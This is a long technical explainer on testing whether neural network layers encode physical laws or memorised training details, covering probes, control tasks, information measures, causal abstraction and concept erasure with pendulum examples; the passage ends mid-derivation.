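# How to tell whether a neural network's layers encode physics or details of its training data

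## The question and the terms it needs

Neural networks now predict many physical systems well, including planetary orbits, fluid flows, the weather and the shapes of proteins. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training adjusts those weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Training does not specify how the network must produce those outputs. The predictions alone often do not show whether a network is accurate because its inner layers represent the quantities and laws that govern the system or because they hold details of the training examples.

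### A pendulum and two networks

For small swings, the time a pendulum takes to swing out and back (its period, T) depends on its length L and on the acceleration of gravity g:

T = 2π√(L/g)

Suppose an engineer trains two networks to predict a pendulum's period from its length, using lengths between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With g at 9.81 m/s², the periods range from 1.42 to 2.46 seconds. Network A comes to encode the law that the period is proportional to the square root of the length. Network B finds the stored example whose length is closest to the input and returns that example's period. If the stored lengths are a millimetre apart, the closest one is at most half a millimetre off, and B's error stays below a thousandth of a second. A person with a stopwatch could not tell A from B within this range. At 4 metres, A gives the correct period of 4.01 seconds, while B returns the period of its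 longest stored pendulum, 2.46 seconds.

Real networks rarely match either case exactly. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that the predictions of an idealised two-layer network of infinite width approach straight lines far from the training data. In their experiments on ordinary networks, this happened almost as soon as the input left the training range, and the networks failed to extrapolate the square root, among other functions. A network that continued from 1.5 metres in a straight line, with the true curve's slope at that point, would predict about 4.50 seconds at 4 metres. That prediction neither copies a stored example nor follows the law. The data between 0.5 and 1.5 metres are consistent with all three functions, and the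 kind of function a learner tends to choose in such a situation is its inductive bias.

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, ran an experiment close to this one. They sampled 1,000 states of a simulated pendulum, each an angle and an angular velocity, added a little noise, and trained two networks to predict how the state changes. One was an ordinary network. The other, an "equation learner", included sines, cosines and products among its building blocks. Inside the training range, the typical error was 0.014 for the ordinary network and 0.010 for the equation learner, against a noise level of 0.01. On a test region that extended to twice the training range, the ordinary network's error rose to 0.364, while the equation learner's rose only to 0.016 because it had found the right formula. However, that formula is a sine, which was already one of its building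 blocks. When Martius and Lampert moved to a pendulum on a cart, whose equations need a division that the equation learner could not express, its advantage almost disappeared.

The difference between A and B matters most to people who want answers about new cases. Engineers use trained networks as surrogates, fast stand-ins for slow simulations, and a surrogate is most useful for conditions that nobody has simulated yet, such as the 4-metre pendulum. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, observe that researchers often trust a surrogate because they can read a physical quantity such as energy from its layers, and argue that this is not a good enough reason. Claims of scientific discovery depend on the same difference. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe the hope that a model trained only to predict sequences will arrive at deeper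 rules, as Kepler's orbits led to Newton's mechanics. If a layer holds a law, a physicist might extract it, perhaps even one that nobody has written down, whereas network B could yield only its training examples.

### Terms

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new list. Each number in the new list is an activation, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the input. For instance, a layer with 64 units represents the input "1.2 metres" as 64 activations.

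Researchers who want to examine a network as it stands keep its weights frozen, or unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the network further on a new task, which changes the weights. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) treats reading a network as a measurement problem and recommends frozen representations because fine-tuning can disturb what it is used to measure. Researchers usually read a frozen representation with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from it. If the probe succeeds on held-out data, which was not used to fit it, the quantity is decodable.

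Two scores recur in this work. R² compares a set of predictions ŷ with the true values y, whose mean is ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean. Correlation ranges from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, regardless of their scale. If a network predicted twice the true value for every period, its predictions would have a correlation of 1 with the true periods but a very low R².

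An out-of-distribution test uses cases whose physical parameters lie outside the training range, like the 4-metre pendulum. Kang, Yue and colleagues ran one on networks that generate video in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained the networks on simulated clips of simple moving shapes and measured the error in the speed of the generated balls. For a ball in uniform motion, a model trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it. The error inside the range was barely above the 0.010 that their measuring method produced on the true videos.

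A foundation model is a network that its makers train on broad data and mean to adapt to many tasks. "World model" is harder to pin down, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) complains that the term has no precise definition. In rough terms it means an internal representation of the state and dynamics of the system that produced the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a stricter version that covers only the state. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into an input (a camera, say), and f₁ the part of the network up to the chosen layer. The layer contains a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

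φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here φ is a simplified description of the world, such as "the length of this pendulum", and g recovers that description from the layer's activations. The definition requires g to be simple because a complicated enough g could compute almost anything from almost any layer. It doesn't depend on how accurately the network predicts. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing, in any useful sense, a model of the game, and Network B is a table of that kind.

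### Four kinds of content

A layer may hold physical content, which remains valid beyond the training data. This content includes general laws, such as the dependence of a pendulum's period on the square root of its length, and the state variables that laws relate to one another, such as the pendulum's angle and velocity at a given moment.

A network's layers may also encode quirks of its training data. No training pendulum was longer than 1.5 metres, and a network could learn that limit as if it were a fact about pendulums. It can also learn rounding errors in the simulator or the wallpaper behind a filmed experiment. Kang and colleagues deliberately created such quirks by training a video model only on fast balls and adding mirror-image copies of the clips, so that the balls moved in both directions. When the model was shown a slow ball, it could make the ball reverse direction partway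 through its motion. In another test, every training ball was red and every square was blue, and the model could turn a red square into a ball.

Network B contains memorised single examples. *Observing how deep neural networks understand physics through the energy spectrum* (Ogure, 2022) examines a network for which this kind of memorisation was a reasonable concern. The network took the shape of a potential (the energy landscape that confines a quantum particle) and predicted the particle's ten lowest energy levels. It had 4.9 million parameters, almost one for each of the 5 million output numbers in the largest training sets. Ogure therefore measured how far each test potential lay from the nearest training potential. Errors were not reliably smaller for closer potentials, and a network trained only on jagged potentials also did well on smooth ones. Ogure concludes that the network understands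 the governing equation. These results are evidence against copying, but they come from the network's outputs and don't show what its layers encode instead.

Quirks and memorised examples together make up sample-specific content. Much of what researchers find in layers is neither physics nor details of the sample. For example, to predict a pendulum's motion well after watching it for a few seconds, a network probably has to hold that pendulum's length, or something equivalent, in some layer. The network did not memorise this value, since it works out a new one for each new pendulum. The value is not a general law either, since it doesn't specify how length and period are related. Such quantities are case parameters, which are lawful but describe only the case at hand.

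Planetary data contain many regularities that don't fit neatly under either "physics" or "details of the data". Vafa and colleagues simulated their training orbits by drawing masses, starting positions and starting velocities at random for each solar system. A network that had never seen a given system could infer the size and shape of an orbit from its first few points and continue the ellipse without representing gravitational force in any layer. A researcher with only two labels would have to call the axes of that ellipse "physics", which credits the network with a law it may not have, or "details of the data", which treats a sound inference as rote copying. Two teams could therefore agree on every activation in a layer and still report opposite results.

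### Four claims in one sentence

"The network has learned the physics" is also ambiguous in what it claims. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) separate three possible meanings: that the network represents the law, that its computation uses that representation, and that the representation holds wherever the law does. The first is worth dividing again, because a quantity can be present in a layer without being easy to read from it. Evidence for one of the resulting four claims does not establish the next.

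Presence is a weak condition. A layer that keeps enough information to reconstruct its input holds everything that can be computed from that input. Any layer of network B that passes the length along therefore "contains" the period, without any use of the square-root law.

Simple readout is a stricter standard, which requires a probe of a restricted kind, usually a linear one, to recover the quantity. Even then, the probe may succeed because of the data rather than the network. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if the same kind of simple function cannot get the same description from the raw input, and probes need other controls too. Chen and colleagues studied a network that shows a real gain. It converts motion-capture recordings of a walking person into the radar signal that the walk would produce. The signal follows the Doppler relation, f = 2v/λ, where v is the speed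 towards or away from the radar, λ is the radar's wavelength and f is the resulting shift in frequency. Neither v nor f appears in the training data. A linear probe for v scored an R² of only 0.019 on the activations that enter the network's time-comparing stage, and 0.761 on the combined output of a group of units inside the network, most of them in that stage. The network had therefore computed a speed between those two points.

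A probe can read a quantity accurately from a network's layer even when the network does not use that quantity. Liao and Cao trained a small network to predict the next state of a simulated pendulum. A linear probe read the pendulum's energy, a conserved quantity that stays constant as the system evolves, from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. They then tested whether the network used this energy reading through an intervention, which is a deliberate change to activations while the network runs. They overwrote the reading with the value from a different state. If the prediction depended on the reading, it should have shifted in step with the new energy, but the correlation between the two changes was −0.01. A quantity counts as used only when changing it inside the network changes the output as its role in the computation requires. By that standard, this network did not use the energy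 encoded in its layer, though Liao and Cao caution that a layer may carry spare copies of a quantity, which an edit to one direction would miss.

The last claim concerns the range of conditions over which a network encodes the physics. Chen and colleagues rescaled the walker's speed and compared the network's response with the Doppler relation. The two matched closely up to 1.16 times the recorded speed, the point at which the fastest movements in the training data would reach the radar's limit of 2.6 metres per second. Towards twice the recorded speed, the network no longer followed the relation closely. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the radar's limit or the limits of the training data caused this. Li and colleagues call a representation that works for only some states of the world a local world model, and suspect that general-purpose systems will have local world models at best.

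The range over which a network must be right depends on which law it is claimed to encode. Network A is right about a 4-metre pendulum, but every pendulum in its training data was on Earth, so nothing in the data required it to treat g as a variable. A 1-metre pendulum on the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s², has a period of 4.94 seconds, but Network A would predict 2.01 seconds.

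## Why accuracy and information content do not settle it

Neither testing a network on more data nor measuring how much information a layer contains about a physical quantity can replace a detailed study of the layers. Matching the whole network to an algorithm is more ambitious, but it also fails unless researchers limit what counts as a match.

### More test data from the same range

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of training points exactly. If f is the true law and x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs, then the function

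f(x) + h(x) · (x − x₁)(x − x₂) … (x − xₙ)

agrees with f at every training point, whatever h is, because one of the brackets is zero there. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the data do not single out one theory.

Many of these functions swing wildly between the training points, so testing them on held-out data would reveal large errors. A table with interpolation is much harder to detect this way. Suppose network B from the pendulum example stored 101 lengths, one for each centimetre between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and drew straight lines between neighbouring entries. The error of straight-line interpolation is at most d²/8 times the largest second derivative of the true function, where d is the spacing. For the pendulum's period, that derivative is about 1.42 seconds per square metre, so the table is never wrong by more than 0.00002 seconds. Halving the spacing cuts this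 limit to a quarter, so more data of the same kind make the table harder to tell from the law.

Accuracy can show that a network is not just a lookup table. With 100 stored values per variable, a table for the pendulum's angle and velocity needs 10,000 entries, and a table for a system with six variables needs a trillion. A network that predicts such a system well after a few thousand examples can't be a plain table. But it may rely on a regularity less general than the physical law, such as the elliptical shape of an orbit. Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of their simulations because it is so small, so each planet in the data follows an ellipse almost exactly. Accuracy on similar orbits therefore can't distinguish a network that only continues ellipses from one that computes gravitational forces.

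### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved a related result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Averaged over every function that could have produced the data, all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs they have not seen. Suppose a learner has to label ten pendulums "fast" or "slow" and has seen the labels of six. There are 16 ways to label the other four. Averaged over those 16, any set of guesses gets two of the four right, however the learner used the first six.

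The theorem's average gives every possible function the same weight, and nearly all of those functions have no pattern. Under that average, interpolation would fail even between two pendulums whose lengths differ by a millimetre. It works on real pendulums because their periods change smoothly with length. The theorem therefore shows that training data alone cannot explain why a network gets unseen cases right, not that networks cannot learn laws or that all learners are equally good at physics. Part of the explanation has to be the network's inductive bias and how well that bias suits the system. Vafa and colleagues build on this with the inductive bias probe, which tests whether a network given a little new data favours functions that respect a proposed world model.

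### Information in a layer, and who can read it

Looking inside the network seems more direct. The usual measure of how much a layer reveals about a quantity is mutual information. Divide a pendulum's possible energies into eight equally likely bands. Before anyone looks at the pendulum, the uncertainty about its band, H(E), is 3 bits. The mutual information between the energy band E and the layer's activations Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces that uncertainty:

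I(E; Z) = H(E) − H(E | Z)

The network computes Z from its input X and nothing else. Under the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, it follows that

I(E; Z) ≤ I(E; X)

Processing can lose information about the energy but cannot add any. If the input is the pendulum's angle and velocity, it already determines the energy band and so contains all 3 bits. If the layer is also invertible, meaning that its activations determine the exact input, then I(E; Z) is 3 bits too, even with random, untrained weights. A full score therefore can't show that the network has learned energy. Mutual information is more informative when a layer discards most of its input but keeps the information about energy.

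Some large networks discard no information about their input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models, the kind behind current chatbots, give different activations for different input texts, both before and after training. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two texts with the same activations. The proof concerns text, which is discrete, and doesn't automatically carry over to a physics network that takes continuous measurements. Even for text, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that invertibility guarantees only that there is one correct input to recover, and that computing it efficiently is difficult.

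Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this difficulty into the measure itself. They first choose a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear functions, and count only what a reader in that family can extract:

I_V(Z → E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E | Z)

Here H_V(E | Z) is the lowest average prediction loss that a reader in V can reach with Z, and H_V(E) is the lowest it can reach without Z. If V contains every possible reader, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear readers with normally distributed errors of fixed variance σ², the formula reduces to R² · Var(E) / (2σ²), where R² is the best score a linear reader can achieve and Var(E) / (2σ²) is constant for a given E.

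A pendulum making small swings shows the difference. In suitably scaled units its energy is

E ≈ ½(θ² + ω²)

where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. Suppose the data are symmetric, so that each state (θ, ω) occurs as often as its mirror image (−θ, −ω). A linear reader of (θ, ω) predicts a + bθ + cω. Write d for bθ + cω. The reader predicts a + d for one state and a − d for its mirror image, although both have the same energy E. The two squared errors add up to

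(E − a − d)² + (E − a + d)² = 2(E − a)² + 2d²

Any nonzero d makes the total larger. The best linear reader therefore gives both inputs zero weight and always predicts the mean energy, so its R² is 0. A linear reader of (θ², ω²) gets the energy by adding the two numbers and halving the result, so its R² is 1.

Both representations determine the energy completely. The second contains less information about the pendulum, because squaring removes the direction of the swing, yet the usable information about energy rises from zero to its maximum. A layer that squares its inputs does part of the energy computation, which increases the usable information but leaves the mutual information with the energy unchanged.

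The result depends heavily on the choice of reader and the choice of data, neither of which is a property of the network. A reader that can square its inputs gets an R² of 1 directly from (θ, ω). If every recorded state has a positive angle and a positive velocity, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the linear reader of (θ, ω) has an R² of 0.94 instead of 0. The representation is the same, but a sloping plane approximates the energy well over that quarter of the possible states.

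Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Some limit its capacity to memorise, which they measure with control tasks, and others report its accuracy alongside its complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this disagreement was never settled, and show that the same problem arises more severely when researchers try to match a network to a whole algorithm.

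### Matching a network to any algorithm

Suppose someone claims that a pendulum network first computes the energy and then uses it to predict the next state. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims with interventions like Liao and Cao's, which move the supposed energy value from one run of the network into another. If the claim is right, the network's output should change just as the claimed algorithm's output does after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

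The energy may not be encoded in any single unit, so the researcher also needs an alignment map. This is an invertible function that rewrites the layer's activations as a list of the same length, in which one entry or group of entries is supposed to represent the energy. The researcher swaps that entry or group and converts the list back into activations. A computer search usually finds the map by adjusting it until the swaps produce the expected outputs.

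Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
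- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption is the invertibility that made mutual information useless, and it causes a similar problem here. Each input produces its own pattern in the layer, so a flexible enough map can encode which two inputs went into a swap. For each output, there are also activations that produce it, so the map's inverse can send the swapped pattern to activations that give the algorithm's answer. The map then does the computation, and the network contributes little beyond a unique label for each input.

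The assumptions are mild but not always true. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the third can fail in some language models. A physical state is a list of real numbers, so the set of possible states is uncountable, although the set of possible digital recordings is countable.

The experiments by Sutter and colleagues go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They tested whether Pythia, a family of open language models, matches an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear and answers accordingly. With a small neural network as the alignment map, the match was perfect on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. When they restricted the map to be linear, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model,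 and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are the right ones, but say they cannot justify it formally, and they cite growing evidence that networks encode some quantities non-linearly. Their dilemma is that a linear map may miss what a network does, a more powerful map can find almost anything, and no principle determines how powerful the map should be.

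Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the theorem is correct but less damaging than it looks. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations far too easily. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network "implements" every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they don't think every such match is explanatory. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do in cases nobody has examined, or after further training, and a contrived map doesn't help with this. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison restated in Turkish lira.

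This reply seems right, and it requires showing that a match predicts something, not just finding one. However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can produce a false match. Suppose a language model has an extra unit that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female, but the unit has no outgoing connections and so affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can blend the two into a single entry. Swapping that entry changes the verb, so the model appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

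They prove that, in general, such a map exists whenever one direction in a layer separates the inputs by some feature, another steers the output, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together. They also found an example in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A nearly minimal linear map made it appear that two dimensions of one layer held the carried "1". When they deleted those two dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model did not use them, but not proof, because other layers may have compensated for the loss. The same could happen in a pendulum network if one direction separated high energies from low and an unrelated direction shifted the predicted velocity.

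### Several explanations of one network

Even simple maps and small networks allow many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every part. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network.

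Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a standard of simplification but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they counted were incompatible. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median count of sub-network readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the count, but only up to about four functions.

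These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger ones trained on richer data may behave differently, though they would want to see that demonstrated. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists do without a unique one in mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a moving body in different terms but predict the same motion. If a network predicts an orbit correctly, it matters little for our question which formulation it uses. The ambiguity is a serious problem, however, when the same evidence fits both a physical law and a table of training examples.

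### What a test has to restrict

A useful test therefore compares the law with a specific rival explanation on cases where the two disagree. The square-root law and the table, for example, give different answers for the 4-metre pendulum. If the claim is about a layer's contents, the rival is often that the result comes from the probe or the map rather than the layer. The natural check is to run the same procedure on the raw input, as Li and colleagues require, and on an untrained copy of the network. If a map can match an algorithm to random weights, matching it to trained weights is not evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

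The test must also limit which readers and maps are allowed, preferably before anyone sees the results. The most common limit is linearity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also prohibits the linear maps in its comparisons from lengthening any vector, so they cannot amplify a faint signal. That would block some of the false matches in *Parasite Features*, which rely on stretching one direction to reach another. It would not block all of them, because Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for pure rotations, which stretch nothing.

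Researchers also have to choose which cases to use for fitting a map and which for testing it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed when they fitted it to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with a completely separate set. An ordinary random split had not revealed the problem. The equivalent for a pendulum is to fit the map at some energies and test it at others, including swings in both directions because a lopsided sample could make a linear reader look better than it is.

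Chen and colleagues go furthest in specifying the comparison in advance. To compare their radar network with the Doppler relation, they use one fixed formula to convert the positions of markers on the walker's body into speeds, and another to reduce the network's output to a single average frequency. No part of this comparison is trained, so the agreement can't come from fitting a flexible map. However, the researcher must already know the law and the quantities in it.

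## Reading physical quantities from frozen layers, and the controls this needs

A probe tests for one quantity in one layer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of 64 units encodes a pendulum's length. The researcher simulates 100 pendulums of different lengths, feeds 100 moments from each simulation to the frozen network and records the layer's activations each time. This gives 10,000 rows of 64 numbers, and the simulator supplies the true length for every row. The researcher then fits the probe on some of the rows and scores it on the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, give the standard linear form. For a numerical quantity, it is

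ŷ = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that make the errors smallest. A small neural network can replace this formula if the layer may encode the quantity non-linearly. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the network the quantity becomes easier or harder to read.

High scores are easy to get for reasons that have nothing to do with learned physics, so a score means little without controls.

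### Raw inputs, untrained networks and shuffled labels

Fitting the same probe to the raw input checks whether a quantity was already readable before the network processed it. The comparison is fair only if the probe has the same form in both places. *The Observer Effect in World Models* fitted linear probes for the internal energy of a simulated turbulent gas. Their readings had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy on a frozen layer of the best network, but only 0.32 on the raw input. This gap doesn't show that the network computed the energy, because the two probes had different forms. The layer's probe applied the same weights at every grid cell and summed the results, whereas the raw-input probe had separate weights for every cell. The input included the gas's pressure, and the energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the grid. A raw-input probe with the layer probe's form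 would therefore need only a weight of 1.5 on the pressure to give the current energy exactly.

Even in a fair comparison, a probe may do better on a layer than on the raw input for reasons unrelated to training. For example, a linear probe cannot compute θ² + ω² from a pendulum's angle θ and velocity ω, but it can often approximate it well from the outputs of a wide layer of ReLU units that have random weights and take θ and ω as input. Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of a score comes from the architecture alone.

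That share can be large. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested a linear probe that labelled each word's part of speech using ELMo, a language network. The probe was right 97.2% of the time on ELMo's first trained layer, and 96.3% of the time when the part of the network that combines words had random weights.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe's score reflects any relation between the activations and the physical quantity. A linear probe with 64 weights and a constant can usually fit 60 rows perfectly, whatever the labels are, but after shuffling, its R² on held-out rows should be about 0 or below. If that R² is clearly higher, information about the test rows has leaked into the fitting.

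### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They gave every distinct word one random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A random label has no connection with grammar, so a probe can get it right only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

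The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have done nearly as well by memorising words. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 while accuracy on the real task barely changed, at 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

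Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gave higher accuracy because it made individual words easier to recognise.

In physics, simulations take the place of words. The researcher gives each simulated pendulum one random number, fits the probe to predict that number from some moments of every simulation, and scores it on the remaining moments. Suppose a probe that is a small neural network predicts the true length with an R² of 0.95 and the random number with an R² of 0.90. Recognising the simulation could explain almost all of its success on length. If a linear probe on the same layer scores 0.93 and 0.30, memorisation explains much less.

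A variant of this control suits quantities that change during a simulation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state, copied into another run of a language model, would lead to the right answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gave every position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between states and labels. Probes using the real labels scored higher than those using the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Velocities could be shuffled in the same way among the moments of a single simulation,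 but shuffling lengths would change nothing, since the length is the same at every moment.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike a real one. A physics probe could be bad at memorising but good at algebra. For example, a probe that can square its inputs would compute energy from angle and velocity but fail to predict the control task's random numbers. It would therefore look highly selective even on a layer that had computed nothing. Comparing it with a probe trained on the raw inputs would catch this problem.

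The other weakness is that a high control score is ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's proposed explanation is that control tasks assume the representation contains nothing that helps with random labels, which is false if the representation makes words easy to identify. In our case, a high control score may mean either that the probe memorises well or that the layer makes each simulation easy to identify.

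*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a count of the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so it rises if the probe stores a long table.

### Splitting by simulation and by physical range

Most researchers hold out some data, but how they split it determines whether a probe can score well on a layer that encodes no physics. Suppose a researcher has 100 films of pendulums, each with a different wallpaper behind it, and fits a probe to predict pendulum length from a layer that encodes only the wallpaper. The researcher takes 100 frames from each film and puts a random fifth of all the frames in the test set. Each test frame then has about 80 frames from the same film in the fitting set. A probe that copies the length from the closest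 match in the fitting set is right every time, with an R² of 1.

If the researcher holds out 20 whole films instead, every test wallpaper is new, so the closest match is an unrelated pendulum. The average squared difference between two unrelated lengths is twice the variance of the lengths, so R² falls from 1 to about −1, although the layer and the probe are the same. Using a linear probe doesn't prevent this, because it can usually assign any length to any wallpaper if the layer has at least as many units as there are films.

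All data with a common origin must therefore stay on the same side of the split, including mirrored copies of a clip and runs that start from almost the same state. For a quantity that is fixed within each simulation, such as a pendulum's length, the sample size is the number of simulations. Ten thousand frames of 100 pendulums contain only 100 lengths, so error bars calculated from 10,000 would be far too narrow. Ideally, the network should not have trained on the simulations used for probing. If a probe works better on the network's training simulations than on new ones of the same kind, the difference suggests that the layer encodes details specific to the training simulations.

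Splitting the data by simulation can still leave nearly identical simulations in the probe's training and test sets. For example, a test pendulum 1.00 metres long may have training counterparts of 0.99 and 1.01 metres. Holding out a whole range of a physical parameter avoids this. *The Observer Effect in World Models* tested its gas probe on nine cooling rates that were not used to train either the network or the probe, which gave the correlation of 0.83.

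A probe's failure on a new range is harder to interpret than a success, because the fault may lie with the probe rather than the layer. Suppose one unit's activation is exactly √L, where L is the pendulum's length in metres. A linear probe fitted to pendulums close to 1 metre long would learn the formula 2√L − 1, which is nearly right for those lengths. At 4 metres it would return 3 metres, even though the layer encodes the length perfectly. The researcher can check for this by refitting the probe on part of the new range. If the refitted probe succeeds on other simulations from that range, the layer still encodes the length and only the old fit failed.

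### Asking the layer's activations which simulation they came from

An identity probe tests directly for sample-specific content. It has the same form as the physics probe, but it predicts which simulation, dataset or simulator produced the input. Identifying individual simulations is the only task that requires a split within simulations, because a probe can't identify a simulation that was absent from its training data. Fitting the probe on the early part of each run and testing it on the late part at least limits how many test frames are adjacent to training frames.

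If 100 pendulums have 100 different lengths, a layer that encodes length precisely also identifies the simulation, so identifying the simulation from a layer doesn't prove that the layer holds anything improper. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of privacy in medical images, makes a distinction that applies here. Imputation is inferring a sensitive attribute merely from its association with a permitted one. Conditional leakage is what the representation reveals about the sensitive attribute among cases where the permitted one is the same.

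If two simulators, P and Q, supply equal numbers of pendulums, and 80% of P's are long but only 20% of Q's are, you can guess a pendulum's simulator correctly 80% of the time just from whether it is long. An identity probe that scores 80% may therefore be reading only length. A more informative test is whether the probe can tell P from Q among long pendulums alone, and then among short ones.

### Erasing identity, and what goes with it

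If a layer does identify the dataset, the next step is to remove that information and see whether the physical quantity is still readable. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. It fits a linear classifier for the unwanted label, takes the classifier's weights w and removes that direction from every representation:

h′ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

A new classifier can often still predict the label from other directions, so the procedure repeats until no linear classifier beats chance. Each round removes more of the layer. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of this with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages. The single projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering the label about as well, and it changed the rest of the representation less.

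*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activations. The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representation:

r(h) = h − M⁻¹PM(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the overall average. M rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which they vary with the label, and M⁻¹ undoes the rescaling.

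The guarantee covers only linear readers, so a small neural network may still recover the label. It also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. As He and colleagues note, a linear identity probe must fall to chance on those data by construction, so the check has to use new data.

A more serious problem for physics follows from the mathematics. Let Zₖ be 1 for moments from simulation k and 0 otherwise. A pendulum's length never changes during its simulation, so

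L = L₁Z₁ + L₂Z₂ + … + L₁₀₀Z₁₀₀

After LEACE has erased simulation identity, every activation has zero covariance with every Zₖ, and therefore with L. A linear probe for length must then fail, even if the network computed the length from the motion without memorising anything. The same applies to the energy of a frictionless pendulum, or to any other conserved quantity. Erasing simulation identity is therefore a valid test only for quantities that vary within a simulation, such as angle and velocity. There must also be far fewer simulations than units, because erasing 100 identities can remove up to 99 directions, and a 64-unit layer has only 64.

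Erasing the simulator instead of the individual simulation avoids this, but correlation causes trouble here too. Imagine a layer that encodes only whether a pendulum is long or short, with average activations m_long and m_short in both simulators. The average for P is 0.8 m_long + 0.2 m_short, and for Q it is 0.2 m_long + 0.8 m_short. The difference between the simulators is

0.6 (m_long − m_short)

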